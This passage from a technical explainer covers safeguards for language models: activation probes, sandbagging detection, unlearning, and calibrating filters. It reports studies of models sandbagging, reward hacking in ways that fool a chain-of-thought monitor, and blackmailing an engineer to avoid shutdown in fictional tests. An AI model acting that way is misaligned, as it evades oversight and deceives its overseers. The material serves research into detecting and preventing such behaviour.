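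Only the complete activations are guaranteed to be at least as useful as the output for every decision. A probe often takes a single layer as input and produces a single score. That score is a garbling of the activations, so it may be less useful than the output for some decisions.

### The same information in another form

An observer who has the text, the model's weights and enough computing power can calculate every activation, so reading the activations can't lower that observer's risk floor.

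The activations also determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For prompts $s$ and $s'$ and model weights $W$, let $r_W(s)$ be the last token's activations in the final layer, and define

$$h(W)=\lVert r_W(s)-r_W(s')\rVert^2.$$

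The prompts collide when $h(W)=0$. The model's components are smooth enough to make $h$ *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the activations differ, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. The random weights at the start of training have zero probability of landing in a set of volume zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it to zero volume, so training doesn't create collisions either. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result covers all of them at once.

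The theorem has exceptions. Two tokens with the same initial representation would produce collisions, and rounding the model's numbers (*quantization*) can too. Because real computers always round, the theorem has to be supplemented with experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations at every position in a layer. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activations, then does the same for each later token. An operator who stores all of a layer's activations is therefore in effect storing the user's text.

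For an unlimited observer who knows the weights, text and activations are therefore equally informative. For a real observer, activations can still make information in the text more usable, in the sense defined earlier, because the model has already done much of the work of interpreting it. Activations can also reveal facts about a model when nobody fully understands it. In principle, someone with the weights could try every possible prompt to find out whether the model is hiding an answer, but a probe may be able to detect this from a single run.

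### Adding a probe to the worked example

Suppose the operator in the worked example adds a probe that fires on 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones. Among harmful answers, and likewise among safe ones, whether the probe fires is independent of the suspicion level. With the original loss values, the six combinations of suspicion level and probe result contribute the following losses.

| Suspicion | Probe | Chance of harm | Loss from passing | Loss from blocking |
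|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Silent | 0.2% | 0.010 | 0.599 |
| Low | Fires | 22% | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Medium | Silent | 1.7% | 0.030 | 0.171 |
| Medium | Fires | 75% | 0.270 | 0.009 |
| High | Silent | 6.6% | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| High | Fires | 92% | 0.540 | 0.005 |

The best wrapper blocks an answer exactly when the probe fires, which lowers the floor from 0.37 to 0.145. The suspicion level no longer affects the decision. The probe dominates the suspicion level by the test for two-valued signals, because the likelihood ratios of all three suspicion levels lie between the probe's ratios of 18 when it fires and about 0.11 when it does not.

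The suspicion level can still be useful alongside the probe. If passing a harmful answer carries a loss of 100, the best wrapper blocks any answer with at least about a 1% chance of harm. Neither signal helps by itself, because even a low-suspicion answer has a 1.6% chance of harm and an answer the probe doesn't flag has a 1.2% chance. An answer that is both low-suspicion and unflagged has only a 0.2% chance. The wrapper can release these answers, about 60% of the total, which lowers the floor from 0.90 to about 0.40.

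These figures hold only if the probe's errors are independent of the suspicion level. If the probe missed exactly the harmful answers with low suspicion, the floor at a cost of 100 would be 0.61. At a cost of 10, the floor would be lowered to 0.11, because the probe would catch every harmful answer with medium or high suspicion.

Real probes and text classifiers seem to make partly different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. The example, however, assumed independent errors, which is a stronger condition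 than lower correlation.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

An early study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. In the later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score combines both, with slightly more weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on live traffic, with the system's verdicts not enforced, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier.

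This system needed about one fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that read everything. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against two-stage text classifiers without a probe. That rate would give 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance, while the saving in computing power is much clearer.

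Google uses probes in its public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower error than either alone, although these estimates were highly uncertain.

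OpenAI also uses probes in its internal monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0", below a reviewer based on a language model.

Alfano and colleagues trained a larger probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a memory that it updates at every token. They compared it with Kimi K3, which read each passage along with the preceding text and gave a harm score. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then ran them on new sessions.

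| Share flagged | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was much better at finding the harmful passages but only slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any. Most of its false alarms on passages came from sessions that contained harm, and a manual check suggested that some of these passages were harmful but mislabeled.

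The probe's advantage came from its training. A language model had produced the training labels from the text alone, using many calls per passage, so the text contained everything needed to reproduce them. The probe learned from about a million of these labels to reproduce them with little compute. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, had only a prompt about the policy on cyber misuse and one call per passage. The comparison shows that a specially trained probe can beat a general-purpose model with such a prompt, but not that activations contain facts about harm that the text lacks.

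With an extra graphics processor for the probe, the system's output fell by 0.6% when it served 64 users at once. Without one, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Anthropic also has the model itself assess a conversation after each reply. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few extra tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't need a separate classifier, and its assessments should improve as the model does.

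### When the inputs change

Training fits a probe's weights to a particular set of activations, and those weights can work poorly on a different kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts that were mostly computer code. They also tested the probes on conversations that gradually became harmful and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

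| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. Another probe, which relied on the highest scores of single tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, probably because long texts offer more chances for a stray high score. Training on long prompts also solved the problem of diluted scores, but it cost 22 times as much.

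The selected probe still missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. Kramár and colleagues cite a study, however, that found probes stronger than language-model classifiers against attacks written in cipher. This is probably because the guarded model has to decode the message before it can help, so its activations contain the meaning in a form a probe can use.

Alfano and colleagues saw similar variation. At the 5% setting, their probe detected 97.8% of harmful artificial sessions and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On data from real deployments, it detected 92.5% and flagged 6.9%. On single requests outside an agent's session, all three text classifiers they tested outperformed the probe at low false-alarm rates. An operator should therefore test a probe on the kind of traffic it will guard, including the longest inputs.

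The probe flagged most of the recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, reducing the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would withstand someone who could adapt to it.

### A lie detector for language models

Activations can add more when the state is a fact about the model rather than about the text, as it was in the tests so far. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates activations into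 words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model treated a session as a test without any mention of this in its text.

A model can also *sandbag*, giving wrong answers to questions it is able to answer, for example to appear less capable in a safety test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from criminal investigation to look for sandbagging. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

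Dingeto's version gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the activations at the last token of each option. Let $x_{q,c}$ be the activations for the correct option of question $q$, and $\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}$ the average for the wrong ones. Over a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly under honest instructions, the method calculates

$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c}-\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}\right).$$

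For a new question, option $j$ scores $r_j=w\cdot x_{q,j}$, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognizes as correct. Comparing options within a question removes the effect of anything they share, such as the topic. Ten questions were enough to find a useful $w$ for Gemma-2-9b.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40, where guessing would score 0.25. It also worked on three versions of Gemma-2-9b that concealed answers without such instructions. One had been trained to sandbag unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the method scored 0.85 on it. The other two came from an outside group. The method scored 0.93 on one that needed a password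 to answer well, and 0.90 on one altered by *circuit breaking*, a training method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous content.

A probe can seem to detect concealed knowledge when it only detects the output. With two options, it can find the answer the model is about to give and choose the other. One such probe scored 0.985, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The method that compares options passed this test. Adding $w$ to the activations of a wrong option also made Gemma-2-9b choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This suggests that the model uses $w$ when it answers.

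To detect concealment without an answer key, Dingeto subtracts the score of the model's chosen option from the highest score of any option. A large difference means the model chose an option other than the one it seems to recognize. The table shows how well this difference separates concealed answers from honest ignorance, measured by AUROC. The text-only detector uses the wording of the question and options, and the black-box detector uses the model's behaviour, including its confidence as measured by its output probabilities.

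| Model | Activations | Text only | Black box | Activations and black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | Not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The black-box detector did slightly better on the circuit-broken model, although Dingeto treats the result as a tie. The last two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so the concealment showed in the output probabilities. Since the model computes those probabilities from its activations, an ideal detector with access to all the activations would do at least as well as one that used only the probabilities. Dingeto's score keeps only part of the information in the activations, and combining it with the black-box features recovered some of what was missing.

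Activations helped most when the model concealed answers confidently. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9b, the black-box detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the wrong answers became more confident, while the activation score stayed near 0.95. The test covered only one model and one form of concealment.

The method also worked without a list of options. Dingeto sampled several of a model's answers to each factual question and used them as the candidates. The method picked the correct one 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance and 54% using the text alone.

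The detector needs an earlier, honest version of the model to calibrate the scores, so an outside auditor may be unable to use it. It also needs a set of candidate answers, which many open-ended tasks don't have. Probes in general can also fail on models trained to defeat them.

Dingeto also tested whether the method can distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge removed by *unlearning*, which retrains a model to lose chosen information. After one unlearning method, recognition in Gemma-2-9b fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition in that field fell to 0.34. Recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so the procedure affected more than its target.

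High recognition is good evidence that a model still has an answer it doesn't give. Low recognition is harder to interpret because the model may have lost the knowledge or never had it, and, as Dingeto acknowledges, a little further training can restore some of what unlearning seems to have removed.

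## Retraining the model

Retraining, which includes unlearning, changes the model's weights, while a wrapper leaves them fixed. It can alter how often the model's outputs are harmful, what the model knows, and how easily harm can be detected from its outputs. Training aimed at one of these often affects the others. For instance, training a model to give fewer wrong doses may also make the remaining wrong doses easier or harder for a filter to detect.

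### What a wrapper could have imitated

Blackwell's theorem can compare a model before and after training only if the state is a fact that training doesn't change, such as the right dose of a medicine. Whether the model's answer is harmful can't serve as the state, because the retrained model gives different answers.

Suppose the right dose of a medicine is equally likely to be 5 mg or 50 mg, and a frozen model names the right dose 70% of the time in both cases. Engineers then train the model on a pharmacist's handbook, which raises its accuracy to 90% in both cases. The likelihood ratios of its answers change from 7/3 and 3/7 to 9 and 1/9. The new ratios lie outside the old range, so the new answers are not a garbling of the old ones. No wrapper that uses only the old answers can be right more than 70% of the time. A wrapper that looks up doses in the same handbook could outperform the retrained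 model, but the handbook would be a new input.

A wrapper can reproduce other results of training. If the retrained model replies "ask a pharmacist" to every question about doses, a filter can substitute the same sentence for the frozen model's answers. If training erases the model's knowledge of doses, so that it is right only half the time, a wrapper can match it by tossing a coin.

In general, a wrapper can imitate a retrained model if the new output is a garbling of what the wrapper reads, including the prompt if it receives one. It can therefore refuse a class of requests, add a warning, leave out details or hide the model's reasoning. It can't supply a fact that its inputs lack, or make the model's reasoning reveal more than it already does. Training can also bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't use in its answers. A wrapper that reads only text can't do this, although the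 lie detector study suggests that a probe sometimes could.

A wrapper that can imitate a retrained model in principle may still be impractical. For example, a filter that recognizes every subtle threat in an agent's emails may need to be as capable as the agent. The equivalence also holds only for users who have to go through the wrapper, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

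### Retraining in the worked example

Suppose training halves the share of harmful answers to 5%, and the suspicion levels remain as informative as before. The chance of harm in a medium-suspicion answer falls from 14.3% to 7.3%, which is below the threshold of 1/11. The best wrapper therefore now blocks only high-suspicion answers, and the floor falls from 0.37 to 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.095 = 0.295.

If the same training also makes each suspicion level equally common among harmful and safe answers, the levels no longer help the wrapper tell them apart. The best wrapper then passes everything, and the floor is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

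| Model | Loss without a wrapper | Loss with the best wrapper | Harmful answers passed, per 10,000 answers | Safe answers blocked, per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.37 | 100 | 2,700 |
| Retrained, same signal | 0.5 | 0.295 | 200 | 950 |
| Retrained, answers look alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 0 |

Tested without wrappers, the two retrained versions would look equally good, and both would look twice as good as the original. When each model has its best wrapper, one retrained version is better than the original and the other is worse. If the answers look alike, training has to cut the harm rate to 3.7% to match the original model with its wrapper.

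The operator also has to reset the filter. With the old filter, which blocks medium answers, the first retrained model would have a loss of 0.335 instead of 0.295.

Training can fail to help even if the remaining harmful answers are no harder to recognize. Suppose it halves the harm rate by fixing only answers that would have had high suspicion, and the fixed answers now have the same mix of suspicion levels as other safe answers. The wrapper was already blocking all of these answers at no loss, so fixing them prevents no further harm. The wrapper now needlessly blocks 30% of them, which raises the floor to 0.385. This loss function does not count the benefit of turning a blocked answer into a useful one, and an operator who values that should include it.

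Retraining can lower the floor more by making the output more informative than by making harm rarer. If training left the harm rate at 10% but made the output as informative as two independent suspicion levels, the floor would be 0.271, which is lower than the floor after halving the harm rate with the original signal.

### Training that makes reasoning less revealing

Training can hide harm without anyone intending it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained models on three tasks, each with a loophole. In a programming task, the model saw two of the three tests for its program and earned the reward by passing those two, so it could write the expected results into the program instead of solving the problem. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The last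 task was to translate a theorem into the language of the proof checker Lean. Any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one unrelated to the theorem.

The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained the programming model on some examples of cheating and put hints in the mathematics prompt to make sure the models would find the loopholes. Another Qwen2.5 model, the monitor, read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was cheating.

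In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. The estimated mutual information between the reasoning and the answer also fell.

The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest. This made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks. In the programming task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps. It then learned to write reasoning that got past the monitor, and went back to cheating.

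To counter this, Anwar and colleagues added a reward for keeping the answer connected to the reasoning. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt $x$. If attempt $i$ has reasoning $z_i$ and answer $o_i$, its score is

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's own probability for the answer. The score is high if the answer is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the reasoning from the other attempts. It is zero if the answer is equally likely after all of them, as a stock answer that uses a loophole might be. The reward divides this score by the length of the answer, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result. It needs no labels showing which attempts cheated.

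A model loses the monitor's reward if its reasoning openly leads to a cheat, and it loses the new reward if its reasoning is unconnected to the cheat. With both added rewards, the programming model stopped cheating during training and the mathematics model never started. Cheating in the Lean task fell substantially but did not stop. In the first two tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict.

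A language model also scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for *coverage*, meaning how completely it accounts for the answer.

| Rewards used in training | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Scores for *legibility*, or how easily a person can follow the reasoning, were above 3.9 out of 4 in every case. Reasoning can therefore be easy to follow but contain very little information about the answer. Coverage can also mislead, since in programming and mathematics it rose when the researchers added the monitor's reward, even though the monitor became less accurate.

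If training with the new reward only adds information to the reasoning, the old reasoning is a garbling of the new, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal monitor can't do worse. But training may also remove some information, and the reward covers everything that connects the reasoning to the answer, including details irrelevant to cheating. When the researchers rewarded both task performance and the monitor's approval, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together in the first two tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. In the Lean task the correlation was −0.1, which may be why the new reward worked less well there.

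A model could also raise its score by copying the answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge model found a deliberate attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases. Estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, although the researchers regard this effect as insignificant. Coverage fell slightly. The risk may be greater for models that are better at working out how their training rewards them.

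Newer models' reasoning may be harder to read. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An operator who switches to a better model may therefore need a different monitor, even if the new model misbehaves less often.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on a wrapper, because users can leave it out. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that anyone can download. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and measured the effect by testing how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

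| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This may be partly because general programming skill also helps with hacking. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. K3.1 Pro was also built on K3, so leaving material out of the additional training couldn't erase what K3 had already learned.

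Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe more general obstacles. Filtering works only if developers find almost all the data that give rise to a capability, and tracing a capability to its data is an unsolved research problem. A model may also infer dangerous information from harmless facts. Some researchers argue that removing all the dangerous material makes a model harder to control, because it forms less developed internal representations of the subject. If so, filtering might also leave less information in those representations for a probe to use.

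Unlearning is applied to a model that already has the knowledge, and it can work even if developers identify only some of the relevant data. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish *removing* a capability, so that nobody can bring it out, from *suppressing* it, so that it no longer appears in ordinary use. Training a model to refuse, or to produce answers that people prefer, mostly suppresses capabilities. Unlearning is meant to remove them, but Siddiqui and colleagues review several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found traces of the supposedly removed knowledge. That knowledge can return through a deliberate attack or by accident, for instance when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

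The data-processing inequality shows what such a return proves. Let $F$ be the removed fact, $W$ the weights after unlearning, $D$ the data for a further round of fine-tuning, and $W'$ the resulting weights. Fine-tuning computes $W'$ from $W$, $D$ and random numbers, so

$$I(F;W')\le I(F;W,D).$$

If $D$ adds no information about the fact beyond what $W$ contains, the right-hand side equals $I(F;W)$. Any information about the fact in the new weights must then have been in the old ones, and unlearning had only made that information harder to use.

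To test whether unlearning removed 1,000 facts from a model, an engineer could fine-tune the model on 500 of them and ask it about the rest. Some of the remaining answers might follow from the first 500, so the engineer should give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that never learned any of the facts. If the unlearned model does much better, it probably still contained the knowledge. If it does no better, the result is less conclusive, because another kind of fine-tuning might bring the facts back.

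Developers can also train a model to resist such attacks. During training, one process repeatedly fine-tunes the model to recover the capability, while another adjusts the weights to make that harder. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that this takes a lot of computing power and that the resulting model is often vulnerable to attacks that weren't used in training, even ones whose settings are only slightly different from those that were.

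### How far better behaviour carries over

The most valuable effect of training would be good behaviour in situations no one thought to write a filter for. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied when this happens, using tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can reach its goal by doing wrong. In one test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

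| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

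Training on examples of good behaviour alone achieved little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Examples in which the AI gave advice were just as effective with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without Claude's final rewrite of each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

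Training on cases similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. In the terms of the worked example, the test result becomes less informative about the model's general conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on the audits.

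In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of these texts resembled the tests. The benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards like those in Anwar and colleagues' tasks.

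Results from other recent work are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

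These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already name and measure, while Lindsey's concern extends to behaviour outside the situations that training covers. An operator can reasonably expect well-designed training to reduce a known failure in somewhat new settings. This evidence does not show that training prevents other kinds of failure, so a retrained model still needs a wrapper against serious harms.

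### Cost and reversibility

A wrapper is usually quick to install, but it uses computing power on every answer and keeps making needless blocks for as long as it runs. Retraining uses most of its resources at the start. In the worked example, halving the harm rate with the same signal saves the equivalent of 0.075 needless blocks per answer. A training run equivalent to 7,500 needless blocks would therefore break even after 100,000 answers.

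The amount of computing needed for training varies enormously. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each run took about 30 minutes on one H200 data-centre graphics processor. Removing knowledge by filtering the training data can mean training a large model from scratch, and if the capability survives, the developer has to adjust the data and train again.

Retraining also makes the existing wrapper out of date. The true probability behind each score changes, as it did for medium answers in the example, and the activations that a probe reads may change too. The operator needs new labelled answers to recalculate the floor, reset the filter and retrain the probe. The budget for retraining should include this work.

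A company that runs its own model can undo either measure. It can switch off a wrapper immediately, and it can reverse retraining if it has kept the old weights and the wrapper settings that suited them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and releasing a later version with less knowledge of dangerous subjects doesn't change them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the growing hacking abilities of models with published weights create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

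Developers may be able to make knowledge removal easier to reverse. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules inside a model. The host can switch these modules on or off, so it could withhold the knowledge from most users and provide it to those with verified credentials without training two models. If the developer published the weights, it would have to leave the modules out, because anyone who downloaded the modules could switch them on.

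## Testing a wrapper and stating what the test shows

The worked example began with known error rates. A real operator has to estimate them from a sample of cases, and the estimates hold only for cases like those in the sample.

### Measuring misses and needless blocks

The operator first draws a random sample of answers from the traffic the wrapper will handle, including answers it would pass, and has people label each one harmful or safe. The operator uses part of the sample to choose the filter's threshold and the rest to test the filter. Using the same answers for both makes the filter look better than it is, because the threshold then fits the quirks of those answers. After fixing the threshold, the operator counts the harmful test answers the filter passes and the safe ones it blocks.

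When 10% of answers are harmful, a test on 2,000 answers includes about 200 harmful ones. If the filter misses 20 of these, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. If the filter misses none of $n$ harmful answers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the same confidence level, so it takes about 60 harmful answers without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 5%.

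If harm is rare, a random sample may contain almost no harmful cases, so testers have to collect them another way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Cheating that people can find may also be easier for a monitor to find, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

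A statement of the result should name the population tested, as in "On English questions about medicines from October's traffic, the filter missed 10% of harmful answers and blocked 30% of safe ones." This statement does not cover other languages, a newer version of the model or users who try to get past the filter. Ray recommends that reports on agents' guardrails also state which data the guardrail trusts, whether the agent can see that a block has happened, and how far an attacker could raise the miss rate.

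### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate within a chosen limit. It assumes that the examples and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one population. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose a filter scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks answers that score at or above a threshold. The operator wants the filter to miss at most 10% of harmful answers and has 19 harmful answers for calibration. The four lowest scores among those 19 are 0.04, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.22.

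| Threshold | Harmful answers missed | (Misses + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.11 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.13 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.22 | 3 | 20% |

The method adds one to the number of misses, as if the next harmful answer were certain to get through. With $k$ misses among $n$ examples and a limit of $\alpha$, a threshold qualifies if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The operator picks the highest qualifying threshold, because a higher threshold blocks fewer safe answers. Here that is 0.11.

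This works because, if no scores are tied, the next harmful answer's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores made up of it and the 19 examples' scores. The filter misses the new answer only if the answer's score is below 0.11, the second-lowest calibration score. The new score must then be the lowest or second lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

This 10% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as future answers, so an unlucky sample can set the threshold too high. With 19 examples and this rule, there is a 42% chance that the chosen filter's true miss rate exceeds 10%, and an 8% chance that it exceeds 20%. An operator who needs assurance about the filter in use should test it on further cases.

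Low limits require many harmful examples. Even if the wrapper misses none of the $n$ harmful examples, the calculated miss rate is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the wrapper can meet the limit only by blocking everything.

### Correcting an existing policy

In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of calibration to a decision policy that people already use and want to change as little as possible. Their wrapper keeps the policy's decision except where switching to a fallback would greatly reduce the risk. They prove that the wrapper meets a risk limit with the fewest changes if it switches first in the cases where the fallback most reduces the chance of a violation.

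In the worked example, the existing policy passes every answer and the fallback is to block. If at most 1% of all answers may be both harmful and passed, the wrapper blocks answers with medium or high suspicion, because harmful answers with low suspicion already make up exactly 1% of the total. It leaves 64% of decisions unchanged.

Because this limit applies to all answers, the calibration sample has to be ordinary traffic, not only harmful examples, and the guarantee depends on how common harmful answers are. If they become twice as common, twice as many get through. A limit on the miss rate still holds in that case, as long as the mix of harmful answers stays the same.

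A fallback that blocks the answer never lets a harmful one through, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the expected risk then stays within the limit. If the fallback instead substitutes a second model's answer, that answer could also be harmful, and more switching could increase the risk. The expected risk can then exceed the limit by an amount of order $\log n/n$. This result holds only for large enough samples and only if a higher score reliably indicates a real benefit from switching. The excess depends on a constant that the operator doesn't know, so a separate test is again worthwhile.

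### What a certificate leaves open

A guarantee from conformal risk control, often called a certificate, bounds the risk but doesn't show that the wrapper is close to its floor. The guarantee holds even if the filter's scores are random numbers. With such scores and a 10% limit on misses, the filter blocks about 90% of harmful answers and about 90% of safe ones.

A good signal can also lead to a bad filter. Suppose the operator in the worked example calibrates on 99 harmful answers, 10 of which have low suspicion. Passing low-suspicion answers gives (10 + 1)/100, or 11%, which is over a 10% limit. The method therefore blocks everything, and the expected loss is 0.9, compared with a floor of 0.37. With a 12% limit, the same sample would have led to the best filter.

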